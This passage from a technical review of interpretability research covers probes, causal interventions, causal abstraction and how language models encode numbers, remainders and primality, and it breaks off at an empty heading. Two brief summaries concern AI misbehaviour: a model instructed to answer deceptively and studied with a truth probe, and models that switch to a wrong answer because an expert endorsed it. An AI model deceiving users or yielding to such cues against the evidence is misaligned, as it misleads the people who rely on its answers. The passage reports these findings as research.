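Probes with similar AUROCs differed several-fold in how much they depended on the nuisance variable. A higher AUROC also did not reliably indicate less dependence. The rank correlation between AUROC and dependence ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 across settings.

Most of the dependence came from the probes' training data. First-person wording is unrelated to sentiment in ordinary reviews, but probes trained on texts where the two were correlated relied on it at least as much as on negation. When target and nuisance were uncorrelated in training, the average shift for the best probes fell to within 0.08 of zero in every setting except the restaurant reviews. Klein also reduced the dependence by selecting probes by their AUROC on texts where target and nuisance disagree. In Qwen, this lowered the ratio for restaurant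 reviews from 0.69 to 0.54, and to 0.34 when the candidates included probes from which Klein had first removed the nuisance directions.

The edits are the weakest part of the study. Klein kept only the edits that two language models both accepted, 93% of them for the biographies but 41% for the restaurant reviews. The two models often disagreed, and one of them had also written the edits in three of the four settings. Klein did include placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms, and these barely changed the scores.

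### Inputs that separate a concept from its shortcuts

Klein's edits are a form of counterexample test. The researcher lists the shortcuts that a probe or model might be using, then finds inputs for every combination of concept and shortcut. If the concept is primality and the shortcut is "ends in 7", the four combinations are 97 (prime, ends in 7), 57 (not prime, ends in 7), 89 (prime, doesn't end in 7) and 90 (neither). The informative cases are 57 and 89, because the shortcut misclassifies them. Trial division can confirm that changing 97 to 57 turns a prime into a non-prime, whereas Klein had to rely on judges to check the edits.

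A single confirmed error shows that one way of reading a hidden state doesn't match the concept exactly, but another way of reading the same state might. Passing a test rules out only the shortcuts it covers. A probe for prime numbers that classifies all four test numbers correctly might still be detecting only divisibility by 2, 3 and 5.

In some datasets, the concept being probed always occurs with a shortcut that the probe could detect instead. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-14B on 250 questions from each of three benchmarks. LogiQA 2.0 questions were labelled deductive (applying rules), ARC-Challenge questions inductive (generalising from patterns) and αNLI questions abductive (finding the best explanation). A linear probe at layer 32 of 40 identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. But each type came from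 its own benchmark, with its own vocabulary and layout, so the probe could equally have been identifying the benchmark.

The researchers then fitted a regression that predicted each hidden state from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the response. They subtracted the prediction and probed what remained. Accuracy fell to about 33.5% (chance is 33.3%), and they concluded that format explained the entire separation.

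That conclusion is too strong, because the benchmark labels and the reasoning labels divide the questions into the same three groups. Subtracting what the benchmark predicts gives all three groups nearly the same average state, which leaves a linear probe almost nothing to use. It would also have removed any real difference between types of reasoning. The experiment does show that the 100% accuracy is not evidence for separate types of reasoning. To find out whether such types exist in the model, researchers would need deductive and inductive questions in the same format and on the same subjects.

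The study's second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers pushed the hidden states from the average for one type of reasoning towards the average for another, then pushed them equally far in 20 random directions. The reported *p*-value of 0.286 means that five of the 20 random directions had at least as large an effect. This gives no sign that the model uses the separation, though 20 directions are a weak test.

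### Changing a state during a run

Such experiments are *causal interventions*, and there are three main ways to do them.

- *Activation patching* replaces a hidden state, or part of it, with the corresponding one from a different prompt.
- *Ablation* removes something from the state. To remove a direction **u** of length 1, researchers replace **h** with **h** − (**h** · **u**)**u**.
- *Steering* adds something, so **h** becomes **h** + *α***v**. The vector **v** is often the difference between the average states of two classes, and *α* sets the strength.

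*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of patching for two-digit addition. In 27 + 64 = 91, the units add up to 11, so a 1 carries over to the tens. In 18 + 11 = 29, nothing carries. If researchers find the part of the state that represents the carry and patch it from the second sum into the first, the model should answer 81. This is more informative than patching the whole state at the end of the prompt, which might transfer the finished answer, "29".

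If an intervention changes the output as predicted, the edited part of the state can influence the output, but researchers still need to check that the effect depends on the concept. In *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026), models answered multiple-choice questions after reading that an expert had picked a certain wrong option. This made three models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to choose that option. Eftekharizadeh then tested whether the models used the expert's opinion again when explaining their answers. In one model, editing the states along a direction that encoded the opinion had a clearly larger effect than editing them along a random direction. But a direction fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76% of that effect, so the result would have looked convincing if random directions had been the only control. Eftekharizadeh also argues that failing such a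 control means only "not established", since the model could use the information through a route that nobody tested.

Ablation can also fail to remove information, because a state can contain the same information more than once. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives the example of a state that stores a yes-or-no value *y* twice, **h** = (*y*, *y*). Suppose a probe reads the first entry, and ablation changes the state to (0, *y*). The probe now fails, but a new probe can read *y* from the second entry. The model's answers get worse if it uses the first entry and stay the same if it uses the second. Either way, the state still contains the information, so the result doesn't show whether the model needs it.

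In small models trained on formal tasks, Jiang found that ablating a probe's direction does not always remove the information the probe reads. In models tracking bracket nesting depth, the ablation reduced accuracy by close to a third, but a new probe could still read the depth as well as before. Jiang therefore used iterative nullspace projection, which removes one direction after another until no linear probe can beat chance. In two pretrained models, this reduced relative accuracy on the task by 71% and 89%, compared with under 3% when equally many random directions were removed. Some representations that had seemed unimportant under single-direction ablation accounted for most of the models' performance on the task. The method may still leave information that only a nonlinear probe can read.

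Interventions that remove more of a concept usually damage other properties too. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) call an intervention *complete* if it fully changes the target property and *selective* if it leaves other properties alone. They tested whether methods could change the grammatical number of the subject in sentences such as "the boy with the keys [...] the door" without affecting the number of "keys". They used separately trained probes to score completeness and selectivity from 0 to 1. The table shows three methods at their best settings in the last layer of the language model BERT. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the other two scores, so it is low if either is low.

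| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep: push the state across several linear boundaries | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM: follow the gradient of a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Iterative nullspace projection | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |

No method was reliable in every layer. The nonlinear methods did better in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12. The low completeness of nullspace projection seems to be evidence against Jiang's method, but Jiang continued projecting until linear probes failed, while Canby and colleagues chose the setting with the best overall reliability and checked it with nonlinear probes. They also point out that every English subject has grammatical number, so their probes were never trained on states like the ones that removal produces.

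*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that scores higher on these measures without using a probe. It changes the hidden state in whichever direction most increases the logit margin between two words, such as "are" and "is". In the last layer, that direction is the difference between the two words' unembedding vectors. Moving the state far enough in that direction gives "are" a higher logit than "is", whatever the state represents, so a changed verb is not by itself evidence that the model uses the subject's grammatical number.

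### What a probe reads and what the model uses

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, combined probing and intervention. They applied an existing linear probe for the truth of factual statements to Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had instructed to answer deceptively. A sparse autoencoder split the hidden state at layer 20 into a sum of 16,384 features, each a fixed vector **d**ᵢ multiplied by its activation *f*ᵢ. They then ranked the features by the size of **w** · **d**ᵢ, which measures how strongly the probe weights the feature, and separately by the gradient, which measures how much a small change in *f*ᵢ changes the logit margin between "True" and "False".

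The two rankings shared only 12 of their top 100 features, though chance would give fewer than one. The researchers then ablated groups of features by subtracting *f*ᵢ**d**ᵢ for each feature. Removing between 16 and 54 features that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's answer for 13 to 27% of statements. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The model still always answered "True" or "False", so the flips weren't a sign of general breakdown.

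The researchers had chosen the shared features partly for their effect on the output, so a larger effect is unsurprising. When they chose features on half of the statements and tested on the other half, the difference shrank to 12.2% against 8.5%. The flips also do not show that the features represent truth. In one test on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only four changed the other way, as if the features simply made the model more likely to output the word "True".

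The study's main finding holds up better: a large probe weight is poor evidence that the model uses a feature. One reason is that the weight ignores how active the feature is, and a feature with zero activation contributes nothing, however large its weight. Intervening on features chosen by both weight and activation flipped 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for features chosen by weight alone.

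### Matching a network to an algorithm

Researchers can also use patching to test whether a model follows a particular algorithm. They choose one of the algorithm's intermediate values, such as the carry in addition, and look for an invertible map φ that rewrites the hidden state as a list of numbers with the carry in a known place. They apply φ to the states from two prompts, copy the carry from one list to the other, convert the result back with φ⁻¹ and let the model continue. If the output always matches what the algorithm would give if its carry were replaced in the same way, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network. In practice, researchers train φ to produce as many matches as possible.

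This test is uninformative if φ can be arbitrarily complex. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under five assumptions, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for its task. The set of possible inputs must be countable, different inputs must produce different states in every layer, and every layer must have some state that leads to each possible output. The network must also be large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order, and it must solve the task.

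Roughly, the match works as follows:

1. Because no two inputs share a state, φ can recover the whole input from the state.
2. It can then compute any intermediate value of the algorithm and put it in the required place.
3. After the swap, φ⁻¹ can choose a state that leads to the output the algorithm would give.

The map does the algorithm's work, and the network only has to keep its inputs distinct and be able to produce every output.

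The experiments went further than the theorem by also matching algorithms to networks that couldn't do the task. In one task, a model reads a text like "Ana and Ben met. Ben gave the book to" and has to continue with "Ana". The algorithm for this task uses one yes-or-no value that records the order of the names. With a nonlinear map φ, the researchers matched the algorithm perfectly to language models with random weights. When φ was linear, the match tracked the model's ability more closely during training. A linear map may miss concepts that a model represents nonlinearly, but a more flexible map can match an algorithm that the model doesn't implement, and researchers have no principle for deciding how much flexibility to allow.

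The nonlinear map mostly failed when the test texts used names that hadn't appeared in training. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) bases its reply to the theorem on whether a map generalises to new inputs. It accepts the theorem, and even grants that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, but denies that every such match explains anything. A good explanation should predict what the system does with new inputs. For example, if a network really checks whether two things are the same, a map found with shapes and faces should still work with arrows. This standard is sensible, but a map has to be tested separately on each kind of input.

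Restricting φ to linear maps doesn't fully solve the problem either, as Sutter and colleagues showed in their 2026 paper on parasite features. Suppose a state has two entries. The first is −3 for a masculine subject and 3 for a feminine one, and it doesn't affect the model's output. The second determines the verb, with "is" for negative values and "are" for positive ones. "The man next to the counter" gives (−3, −1) and "the woman next to the counter" gives (3, −1), so the model writes "is" after both.

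We can now patch only the component along the diagonal (1, 1) from the second state into the first. The states differ by (6, 0), which has a component of (3, 3) along the diagonal, so the first state becomes (0, 2) and the model writes "are". Swapping the gender changed the verb because the patch connected two directions that are unrelated in the model, but the result looks as if the model followed a rule that women take plural verbs. Sutter and colleagues call this result a *parasite feature*. They prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another controls the output.

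They found such a map for the nonsensical gender rule in the language model Pythia-1B and another for the carry in Llama-3.1-8B. The second is more worrying because researchers would expect to find a carry. Removing the two dimensions the map used lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. That small drop isn't decisive by Jiang's argument, because the model may have another copy of the carry. Stronger evidence is that the same approach could make the carry change the answer by amounts other than 10, which no correct method of addition would do.

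### The tests and the three requirements

The table sets out what each test can contribute on consistency, compositionality and verifiability, assuming that researchers have used the controls described above.

| Test | Consistency | Compositionality | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Probing** | Supports it if one fixed probe gives the same reading across rewordings and subjects and obeys the laws of logic. Violations refute it for that probe. | Supports it if a simple function fitted to some combinations predicts the states for others. Failure refutes that function only. | One wrong reading refutes an exact match. Correct readings on a sample can only limit the likely error rate. |
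| **Causal intervention** | Supports it if the same edit has the same effect across rewordings and subjects. Different effects count against a single shared mechanism. | Supports it if swapping one part changes the output as the rule predicts and leaves the other parts alone. Failure counts against the proposed location or map. | Can support the claim that the model uses the reading on the tested inputs. Cannot show that the reading is correct on every input. |
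| **Counterexample test** | Two equivalent statements with different readings refute it. A pass excludes only the shortcuts tested. | Familiar parts in a new arrangement, such as "7 divides 91" and "91 divides 7", can refute a rule that ignores order. A pass supports the rule for the arrangements tested. | One confirmed counterexample refutes an exact match. A pass proves one only if the test covers every input in the stated range. |

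## Remainders, divisibility and primality

A model that tested numbers for primality by trial division would have to compute remainders. Whether its hidden states contain these remainders depends on how the model encodes numbers, and researchers have found several kinds of encoding.

### How models encode numbers

One kind of code represents a number's approximate size. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) describes linear probes that predict the logarithm of a number from its hidden state. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, fitted similar probes to seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In Mistral-7B, the median error was about 2.3% of the number's value in short synthetic questions and about 19% in scientific papers. When they used the predicted sizes to pick the larger of two numbers, accuracy fell to chance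 for numbers within about 15% of each other. Estimates this coarse can't distinguish 91 from 97, which is less than 7% larger.

Models also encode digits. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) tested Llama 3 8B on comparing pairs of numbers that differ in one digit. The model was wrong on 6% of pairs that differed in the units, 3% in the tens and 8% in the hundreds, so closeness in value made little difference. If the model compared numbers only by approximate size, it should have confused 121 with 122 far more often than 121 with 221. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* reports that when researchers ask models how similar two numbers are, the answers depend both on numerical closeness and on how alike the numbers look as strings of digits.

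A third kind of code is periodic. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a generalised helix, a curve that winds around as it advances. Progress along the helix can encode a number's size, and the angle can encode its position in a repeating cycle. On a cycle of length 10, for example, 7, 17 and 27 have the same angle. That angle gives the remainder on division by 10, so periodic codes are the natural place to look for divisibility.

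### Why a periodic pattern is not enough

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, tested whether periodic codes really let a probe read remainders. They studied the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999, each of which is a single token in Llama 3's vocabulary. To find periodic patterns they used the discrete Fourier transform. If **e**(*n*) is the embedding of *n* and there are N numbers, the transform for period T is

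**F** = (1/√N) Σ **e**(*n*) exp(−2π*i* *n*/T),

where the sum runs over all *n* from 0 to N − 1 and *i* is the square root of −1. The exponential factor goes once around a circle every T numbers, so **F** is large if the embeddings contain a pattern that repeats with period T. The squared length of **F** is the *power* at that period, and a peak in power relative to neighbouring frequencies is a *spike*.

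For T = 2, the factor is 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones, so **F** is the sum of the even numbers' embeddings minus the sum of the odd numbers' embeddings, divided by √N. Any power at period 2 therefore means only that the average even embedding differs from the average odd one. For larger T, the combined power at the frequencies 1/T, 2/T, …, (T − 1)/T is N times the variance of the average embeddings of the T remainder classes.

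Every language model Fu and colleagues examined had spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10, as did older word embeddings. But they prove that power at period T is necessary but not sufficient for a linear probe to read *n* mod T, the remainder when *n* is divided by T. Without that power, all the remainder classes have the same average. Even when the averages differ, the classes can overlap almost completely.

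Their proof of the second half uses embeddings with a single entry, e(*n*) = A*r* + B*m*, where *r* is the remainder of *n* on division by T and *m* is the number of whole times T goes into *n*. Take T = 2, A = 1 and the eight numbers from 0 to 7:

| *n* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| *m* | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
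| e(*n*) with B = 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| e(*n*) with B = 10 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 | 30 | 31 |

With B = 0.1, every even number is at 0.3 or below and every odd number is at 1 or above, so a threshold of 0.65 separates them perfectly. With B = 10, even and odd numbers alternate along the line, and no threshold classifies more than five of the eight correctly. Yet in both cases the odd average exceeds the even average by exactly 1, and the power at period 2 is 4²/8 = 2. For 1,000 numbers with B = 10, the best threshold is 50.1% accurate.

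The first half of the theorem is slightly too strong because it covers every linear probe. Suppose two even numbers have embeddings −1 and 1 and two odd numbers both have 0. The averages are equal, but a threshold at 0.5 classifies three of the four correctly. The claim holds for logistic regression, which Fu and colleagues used, because its best fit gives the embeddings zero weight when balanced classes have equal averages.

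### The same spikes in different networks

The overlap in the constructed example also occurs in trained networks. Fu and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, on the same 10 billion tokens. They scored the probes with Cohen's kappa, which corrects accuracy for guessing. With T equally common classes,

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T).

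κ is 0 for guessing and 1, or 100%, for perfect classification. A negative κ means the probe did worse than guessing. A mod 10 probe that is 86.9% accurate has a κ of (0.869 − 0.1)/0.9, or about 85%.

The transformer's κ was 96% for mod 2 and 85% for mod 10. The LSTM stayed at chance for every remainder, even though it had more power at period 10 than the transformer. Its embeddings varied so much within each remainder class along the relevant directions that the classes overlapped. Adding residual connections, which carry each layer's input forward as in transformers, raised the LSTM's κ to 85% for mod 2 and 39% for mod 10.

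Spikes can come from word frequencies alone. A count of how often each number occurs in the training text has spikes at 2, 5 and 10, presumably because people write round numbers so often. Fu and colleagues also replaced every number in the text with a random one, keeping the overall frequencies the same. A transformer trained on this text had nearly the same spikes as before, but its probes fell to chance accuracy. A spike therefore doesn't show that a model has learned remainders, because it could just reflect how often people write 10, 50 and 100.

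A linear probe's low score can also be misleading. In the transformer trained on ordinary text, κ was 85% for mod 10 but only 64% for mod 5. The last digit determines both remainders, so reducing the mod 10 probe's predictions mod 5 would give *n* mod 5 more accurately than the mod 5 probe did. The mod 5 task is harder for a linear probe because it has to group last digits 3 with 8 and 4 with 9 using one linear score per class.

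### Eight pretrained models

Fu and colleagues also fitted probes to the number embeddings of eight existing models, ranging from GPT-2 and GPT-2 XL, both from 2019, to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3. The table gives κ in per cent. The two Mamba models are not transformers.

| Model | mod 2 | mod 3 | mod 5 | mod 7 | mod 9 | mod 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 99.4 | −3.5 | 98.5 | −9.4 | −6.9 | 99.9 |
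| GPT-2 XL | 99.8 | −10.4 | 98.4 | −12.8 | −8.7 | 99.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 100.0 | 34.3 | 99.7 | −7.1 | −2.9 | 99.8 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 99.8 | 99.4 | 99.9 | 5.7 | 30.6 | 99.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100.0 | 73.7 | 99.9 | −10.1 | −1.1 | 99.9 |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 100.0 | 48.5 | 100.0 | −8.1 | 3.3 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | −10.2 | 10.5 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 99.8 | 84.4 | 92.0 | 99.9 |

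Remainders are easy to read from the hidden states when the last digit determines them. Remainders mod 3 are readable in some of the models, but remainders mod 7 are readable only in DeepSeek-V3, and even there a κ of 84.4% means that the readout is wrong for about 13% of numbers.

These results concern embeddings, and each model has single-token embeddings for at most 1,000 numbers. Training could store the properties of each number separately, so a good mod 7 probe here doesn't show that the model can divide by 7. Longer numbers are a better test because the model has to combine several tokens. For numbers up to 999,999, the researchers probed the hidden state of the last token in a middle layer of seven of the models, leaving out DeepSeek-V3. κ was at least 97% for mod 2, 5 and 10, but between −2% and 3% for mod 7. The last token always includes the last digit, which is enough to determine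 the remainder for 2, 5 and 10, while the remainder for 7 depends on every digit.

Which remainders probes can recover also depends on the base the numbers are written in, although primality does not. When Fu and colleagues trained models on addition in base 15, the probes could recover remainders mod 3, 5 and 15, but in base 16 they stayed at chance.

### How far small divisors go towards primality

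Of the 1,000 numbers from 0 to 999, 168 are prime. The table shows how well some simple rules would pick them out if a probe could read divisibility by 2, 3, 5 and 7 perfectly.

| Rule: call *n* prime if it is … | Accuracy | Non-primes called prime | Primes missed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (never) | 83.2% | 0 | 168 | 0.50 |
| not divisible by 2 or 5 | 76.4% | 234 | 2 | 0.85 |
| not divisible by 2, 3 or 5 | 89.6% | 101 | 3 | 0.93 |
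| not divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7 | 93.2% | 64 | 4 | 0.95 |

Always answering "not prime" is more accurate than checking for divisibility by 2 and 5, although it gives no information about any particular number. The AUROC shows this, but the last rule still scores 0.95, which many studies would report as a success.

The four primes the last rule misses are 2, 3, 5 and 7, and one of the 64 non-primes it accepts is 1. An experimenter could correct those five errors by hand, but 63 composite numbers would remain, beginning with 121 = 11 × 11, 143 = 11 × 13 and 169 = 13 × 13. To exclude them all, the rule would also need divisibility by 11, 13, 17, 19, 23, 29 and 31, none of which Fu and colleagues tested. For numbers up to 999,999, it would need divisibility by every prime up to 997.

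A better test would run the primality probe only on the 228 numbers that the last rule accepts, of which 164 are prime. A probe that had learned only the rule would give them all the same score, so its AUROC would be 0.5. Any better result would require information beyond divisibility by the first four primes.

Lowry-Duda (2025), in *Studying number theory with deep learning*, shows a trained transformer relying on a shortcut of this kind. The transformer had to decide whether a number is *squarefree*, meaning that no square greater than 1 divides it. For example, 30 is squarefree, but 12 is not because 4 divides it. The network received each number's remainders on division by the first 100 primes instead of its digits, and these remainders make it hard to tell whether 4 or 9 divides the number. It reached 70.6% accuracy on numbers up to 10¹³, about 61% of which are squarefree.

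Those remainders determine each number, so the network could in principle have reconstructed the number and factorised it. But a second network that received only the remainders on division by 2 and 3 reached 70.1% accuracy. Lowry-Duda traced this result to whether the number is odd or even. An odd number is squarefree with probability 0.81 and an even number with probability 0.41, so guessing "squarefree" for odd numbers and "not squarefree" for even ones is right about 70% of the time. Nearly all the accuracy came from this correlation, so the first network had not learned to recognise squarefree numbers, even though its input contained enough information to identify them.

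*Testing Transformer Learnability on the Arithmetic Sequence of Rooted Trees* (Breccia, Gerace and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar pattern in earlier work, where networks often predict arithmetic properties accurately only if researchers include features such as remainders in the input. Breccia and colleagues trained a transformer on a long sequence in which each whole number is replaced by a code for the form of its factorisation, with the same code for every prime. The transformer predicted about 40% of the codes correctly from the preceding ones, well above the accuracy of a simpler statistical model, and did equally well on numbers around 10¹⁵. This shows that it learned regularities in the sequence, but not that it can tell whether a given number is prime.

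Transformers can still compute exact number properties. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (Mehta, Singh and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent wrote the weights of small transformers directly in code, without training. One of them finds the greatest common divisor of two three-digit numbers A and B by repeatedly replacing the pair with |A − B| and the smaller of the two. For 91 and 35, the pairs are (56, 35), (21, 35), (14, 21), (7, 14), (7, 7), (0, 7) and (7, 0), so the answer is 7. The network repeats one block of three neurons 1,000 times because a pair such as 999 and 1 needs that many steps.

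The network scored 100% on 2,000 new examples, as did the agent's networks for 12 other algorithmic tasks. Mehta and colleagues warn that this doesn't guarantee correct answers on all inputs. But unlike with a trained language model, researchers know the algorithm the weights follow and can say in advance what each intermediate value should be.

### Searching for primality itself

Ryskina and Knight (2021), in *Learning Mathematical Properties of Integers*, probed directly for primality, though not in a transformer language model. They trained vectors for whole numbers on the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a database of over 300,000 sequences such as the Fibonacci numbers. They fitted logistic-regression probes to the numbers from 1 to 1,000 and tested them on those from 1,001 to 2,000. A probe that always answered "not prime" would be 87% accurate in the test range.

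| Vectors | Divisible by 3 | Prime |
|---|---|---|
| Always the commoner answer | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| GloVe, trained on web text | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| LSTM, trained on the encyclopedia | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| FastText with digit groups, trained on the encyclopedia | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| FastText without digit groups, trained on the encyclopedia | 0.98 | 1.00 |

FastText gives similar vectors to items that appear in similar contexts. Its accuracy of 1.00 on primes is rounded, so the probe may have made up to about five mistakes, but that is still impressive for numbers outside the probe's training data.

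The probe is unlikely to detect primes by excluding divisors, since the other column shows that the same vectors were less reliable on divisibility by 3. A simpler explanation is that the vectors may reflect which numbers appear together in lists of primes, because the encyclopedia they were trained on contains the sequence of primes. The probe was not trained on the numbers above 1,000, but the vectors were learned from data that included them. Ryskina and Knight also looked for the numbers whose vectors were closest to the average of the vectors for 73, 97 and 83. The top six were 79, 71, 67, 89, 77 and 103, all prime except 77, which is 7 × 11.

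No published probe or causal intervention from 2025 or 2026 appears to target primality in the hidden states of a large language model. The existing evidence is mostly indirect. Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of features found in open models, lists a Gemma-2-2B feature automatically labelled "references to prime numbers and prime ministers". This feature seems to track the word "prime" rather than the property of being a prime number.

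*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) describes a model that was asked whether 10463 is prime. The model answered no and gave the factorisation 103 × 101, but that product is 10403, and 10463 is prime. The study linked the false factors to three pieces of the prompt, "104", "63" and "prime". The model produced the same factors when those pieces appeared in a nonsensical sentence about a "magnificent" prime number. This is one example from an older model, but the error looks more like an association between pieces of text than a failed division.

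A correct answer about whether a number is prime does not show that a model's hidden states represent primality as soon as it has processed the number. The model can write out a trial division over many tokens, or run a program, and then report the result. Its hidden states may represent primality only once the division or the program's output is in its context.

### Whether models use their number codes

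The evidence that models use their number codes is better for addition. On a circle with ten equally spaced positions, each step is 36°, so 7 lies at 252° and 5 at 180°. Adding the angles gives 432°, which is the same direction as 72°, the position of 2, and 2 is the last digit of 7 + 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that models add numbers in roughly this way, using a "Clock algorithm" that combines the helices for two numbers into the helix for their sum.

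They report strong causal evidence that models use the helix for addition and subtraction, and some evidence that it matters for multiplication, integer division and remainders. The parasite features described by Sutter and colleagues are a reason for caution, since an edit can produce the predicted answer by connecting unrelated directions. Even if the Clock account is right, it doesn't extend to primality, because adding in base 10 requires cycles that fit base 10, and a model could add perfectly without a cycle of length 7 or 11.

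Fu and colleagues took the transformer trained on ordinary text and the one trained on text with randomised numbers, and trained both further on six-digit and nine-digit addition. The first, whose embeddings had readable remainders, learned markedly faster. This fits the idea that remainders help, but randomising the numbers also removed everything else the model could have learned about them, such as their order.

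### What probes read and what models answer

Yuchi and colleagues also asked models questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" They compared the models' answers with those of a linear probe on the hidden state at the end of the question. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of the models' answers after ordinary fine-tuning on the task.

| Model | Answers | Probe | Answers after fine-tuning |
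|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 50.0% | 96.4% | 95.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.8% | 98.4% | 94.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 53.4% | 93.5% | 87.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.1% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8% | 95.6% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2% | 97.4% | 84.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 98.9% | 96.2% |

The large gap in the first two columns comes from a comparison that favours the probe. The probe learned from many labelled questions of the same form, whereas the models saw one worked example in the prompt. Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B almost always chose the second number, apparently copying the form of the example. Fine-tuning gave the models similar practice and closed most of the gap. The models made no mistakes when both numbers were in the same notation, so the difficulty was specific to mixing notations.

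Yuchi and colleagues then fine-tuned the models both to answer correctly and to make the comparison easier for a probe to read. Average accuracy rose from 91.6% to 94.8%, with gains in six of the seven models. They take this as evidence that better internal representations lead to better answers. But they didn't edit the hidden states during a run, so the experiment doesn't show that the models' answers depend on the direction the probe reads.

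Researchers can also look for errors by comparing what a model computes with what it outputs. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) tested this on Gemma 2B with sums such as 652 + 185. One probe would predict the first digit of the answer the model was about to give, another would predict the first digit of the correct answer, and the two together would predict whether the model would be wrong. Linear probes did poorly in all 26 layers, so the researchers turned to circular probes, which map a state to a point on a circle and read the digit from its angle. However, a linear classifier with a separate score for each digit can draw the same boundaries as a circular probe, so the linear probes may have failed because of how the researchers fitted them, on only 560 sums, rather than because of what the states contain.

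Few of these readings meet the standard of consistency. Yuchi and colleagues fitted one probe for size to both ordinary and scientific notation, and it explained over 99.8% of the variance in the logarithms. But a probe fitted only to ordinary notation explained 56% of the variance for numbers in scientific notation, and one fitted only to scientific notation explained 34% for numbers in ordinary notation. Kvinge, Coda and colleagues found a similar problem with divisibility in *Probing the Limits of Mathematical World Models in LLMs*. Models given an expression *a* × *b* stored a good deal of information about what divides *a* and *b*, but the representations tended to be local and not robust. A number's divisors don't change with the expression it appears in, so a representation of divisibility that holds only locally doesn't fully capture the concept.

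## Exact Boolean rules and the limits of one forward pass

When a model fails to represent remainders on division by 7, the cause could be its training or the design of transformers in general. A transformer produces each token with one forward pass through a fixed number of layers. Theorists have shown that, because the number of layers is fixed, a single pass cannot compute some exact rules. It can easily compute others, and small networks have learned a few of them.

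### A fixed number of steps

He, Fan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Ceiling of a Task* that a model with L layers can do at most L steps in sequence within one forward pass, because each layer works only from the states of the layer below. A longer prompt adds hidden states, which allows more computation in parallel but no more steps in sequence.

Theorists make this precise by comparing transformers with Boolean circuits, networks of gates that take in bits and output a bit. A circuit's depth is the longest path from an input to the output. A circuit class contains families of circuits, with one circuit for each input length *n*. Three classes matter here:

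- **AC⁰** circuits have a fixed depth, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with *n*. The gates are AND, OR and NOT, and an AND or OR gate can take any number of inputs.
- **TC⁰** circuits can also use majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. These gates let a circuit count in a single step.
- **NC¹** circuits use gates with at most two inputs, but their depth can grow with the logarithm of *n*.

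AC⁰ is strictly smaller than TC⁰, which lies inside NC¹. Most theorists believe that TC⁰ is also strictly smaller than NC¹, but this is much harder to prove.

The complexity class that bounds a transformer depends on its attention and numerical precision. He and colleagues build on a 2023 theorem by Merrill and Sabharwal, which places a forward pass in TC⁰ if the number of layers is fixed, the context length is polynomial in *n* and each number has on the order of log *n* bits. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), TC⁰ also contains softmax transformers with fixed precision. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) tightens this bound to AC⁰, because a model with fixed precision can't count arbitrarily high. The survey *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) also puts encoders in AC⁰ if they use hard attention, where each head reads only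 the highest-scoring position instead of averaging over all of them.

The same limits apply to linear probes, because a probe adds only a dot product and a comparison, which a TC⁰ circuit can also compute. If a concept lies outside TC⁰, no linear probe on the states of one forward pass can classify every input correctly, however the model was trained.

### Parity, nested formulas and primes

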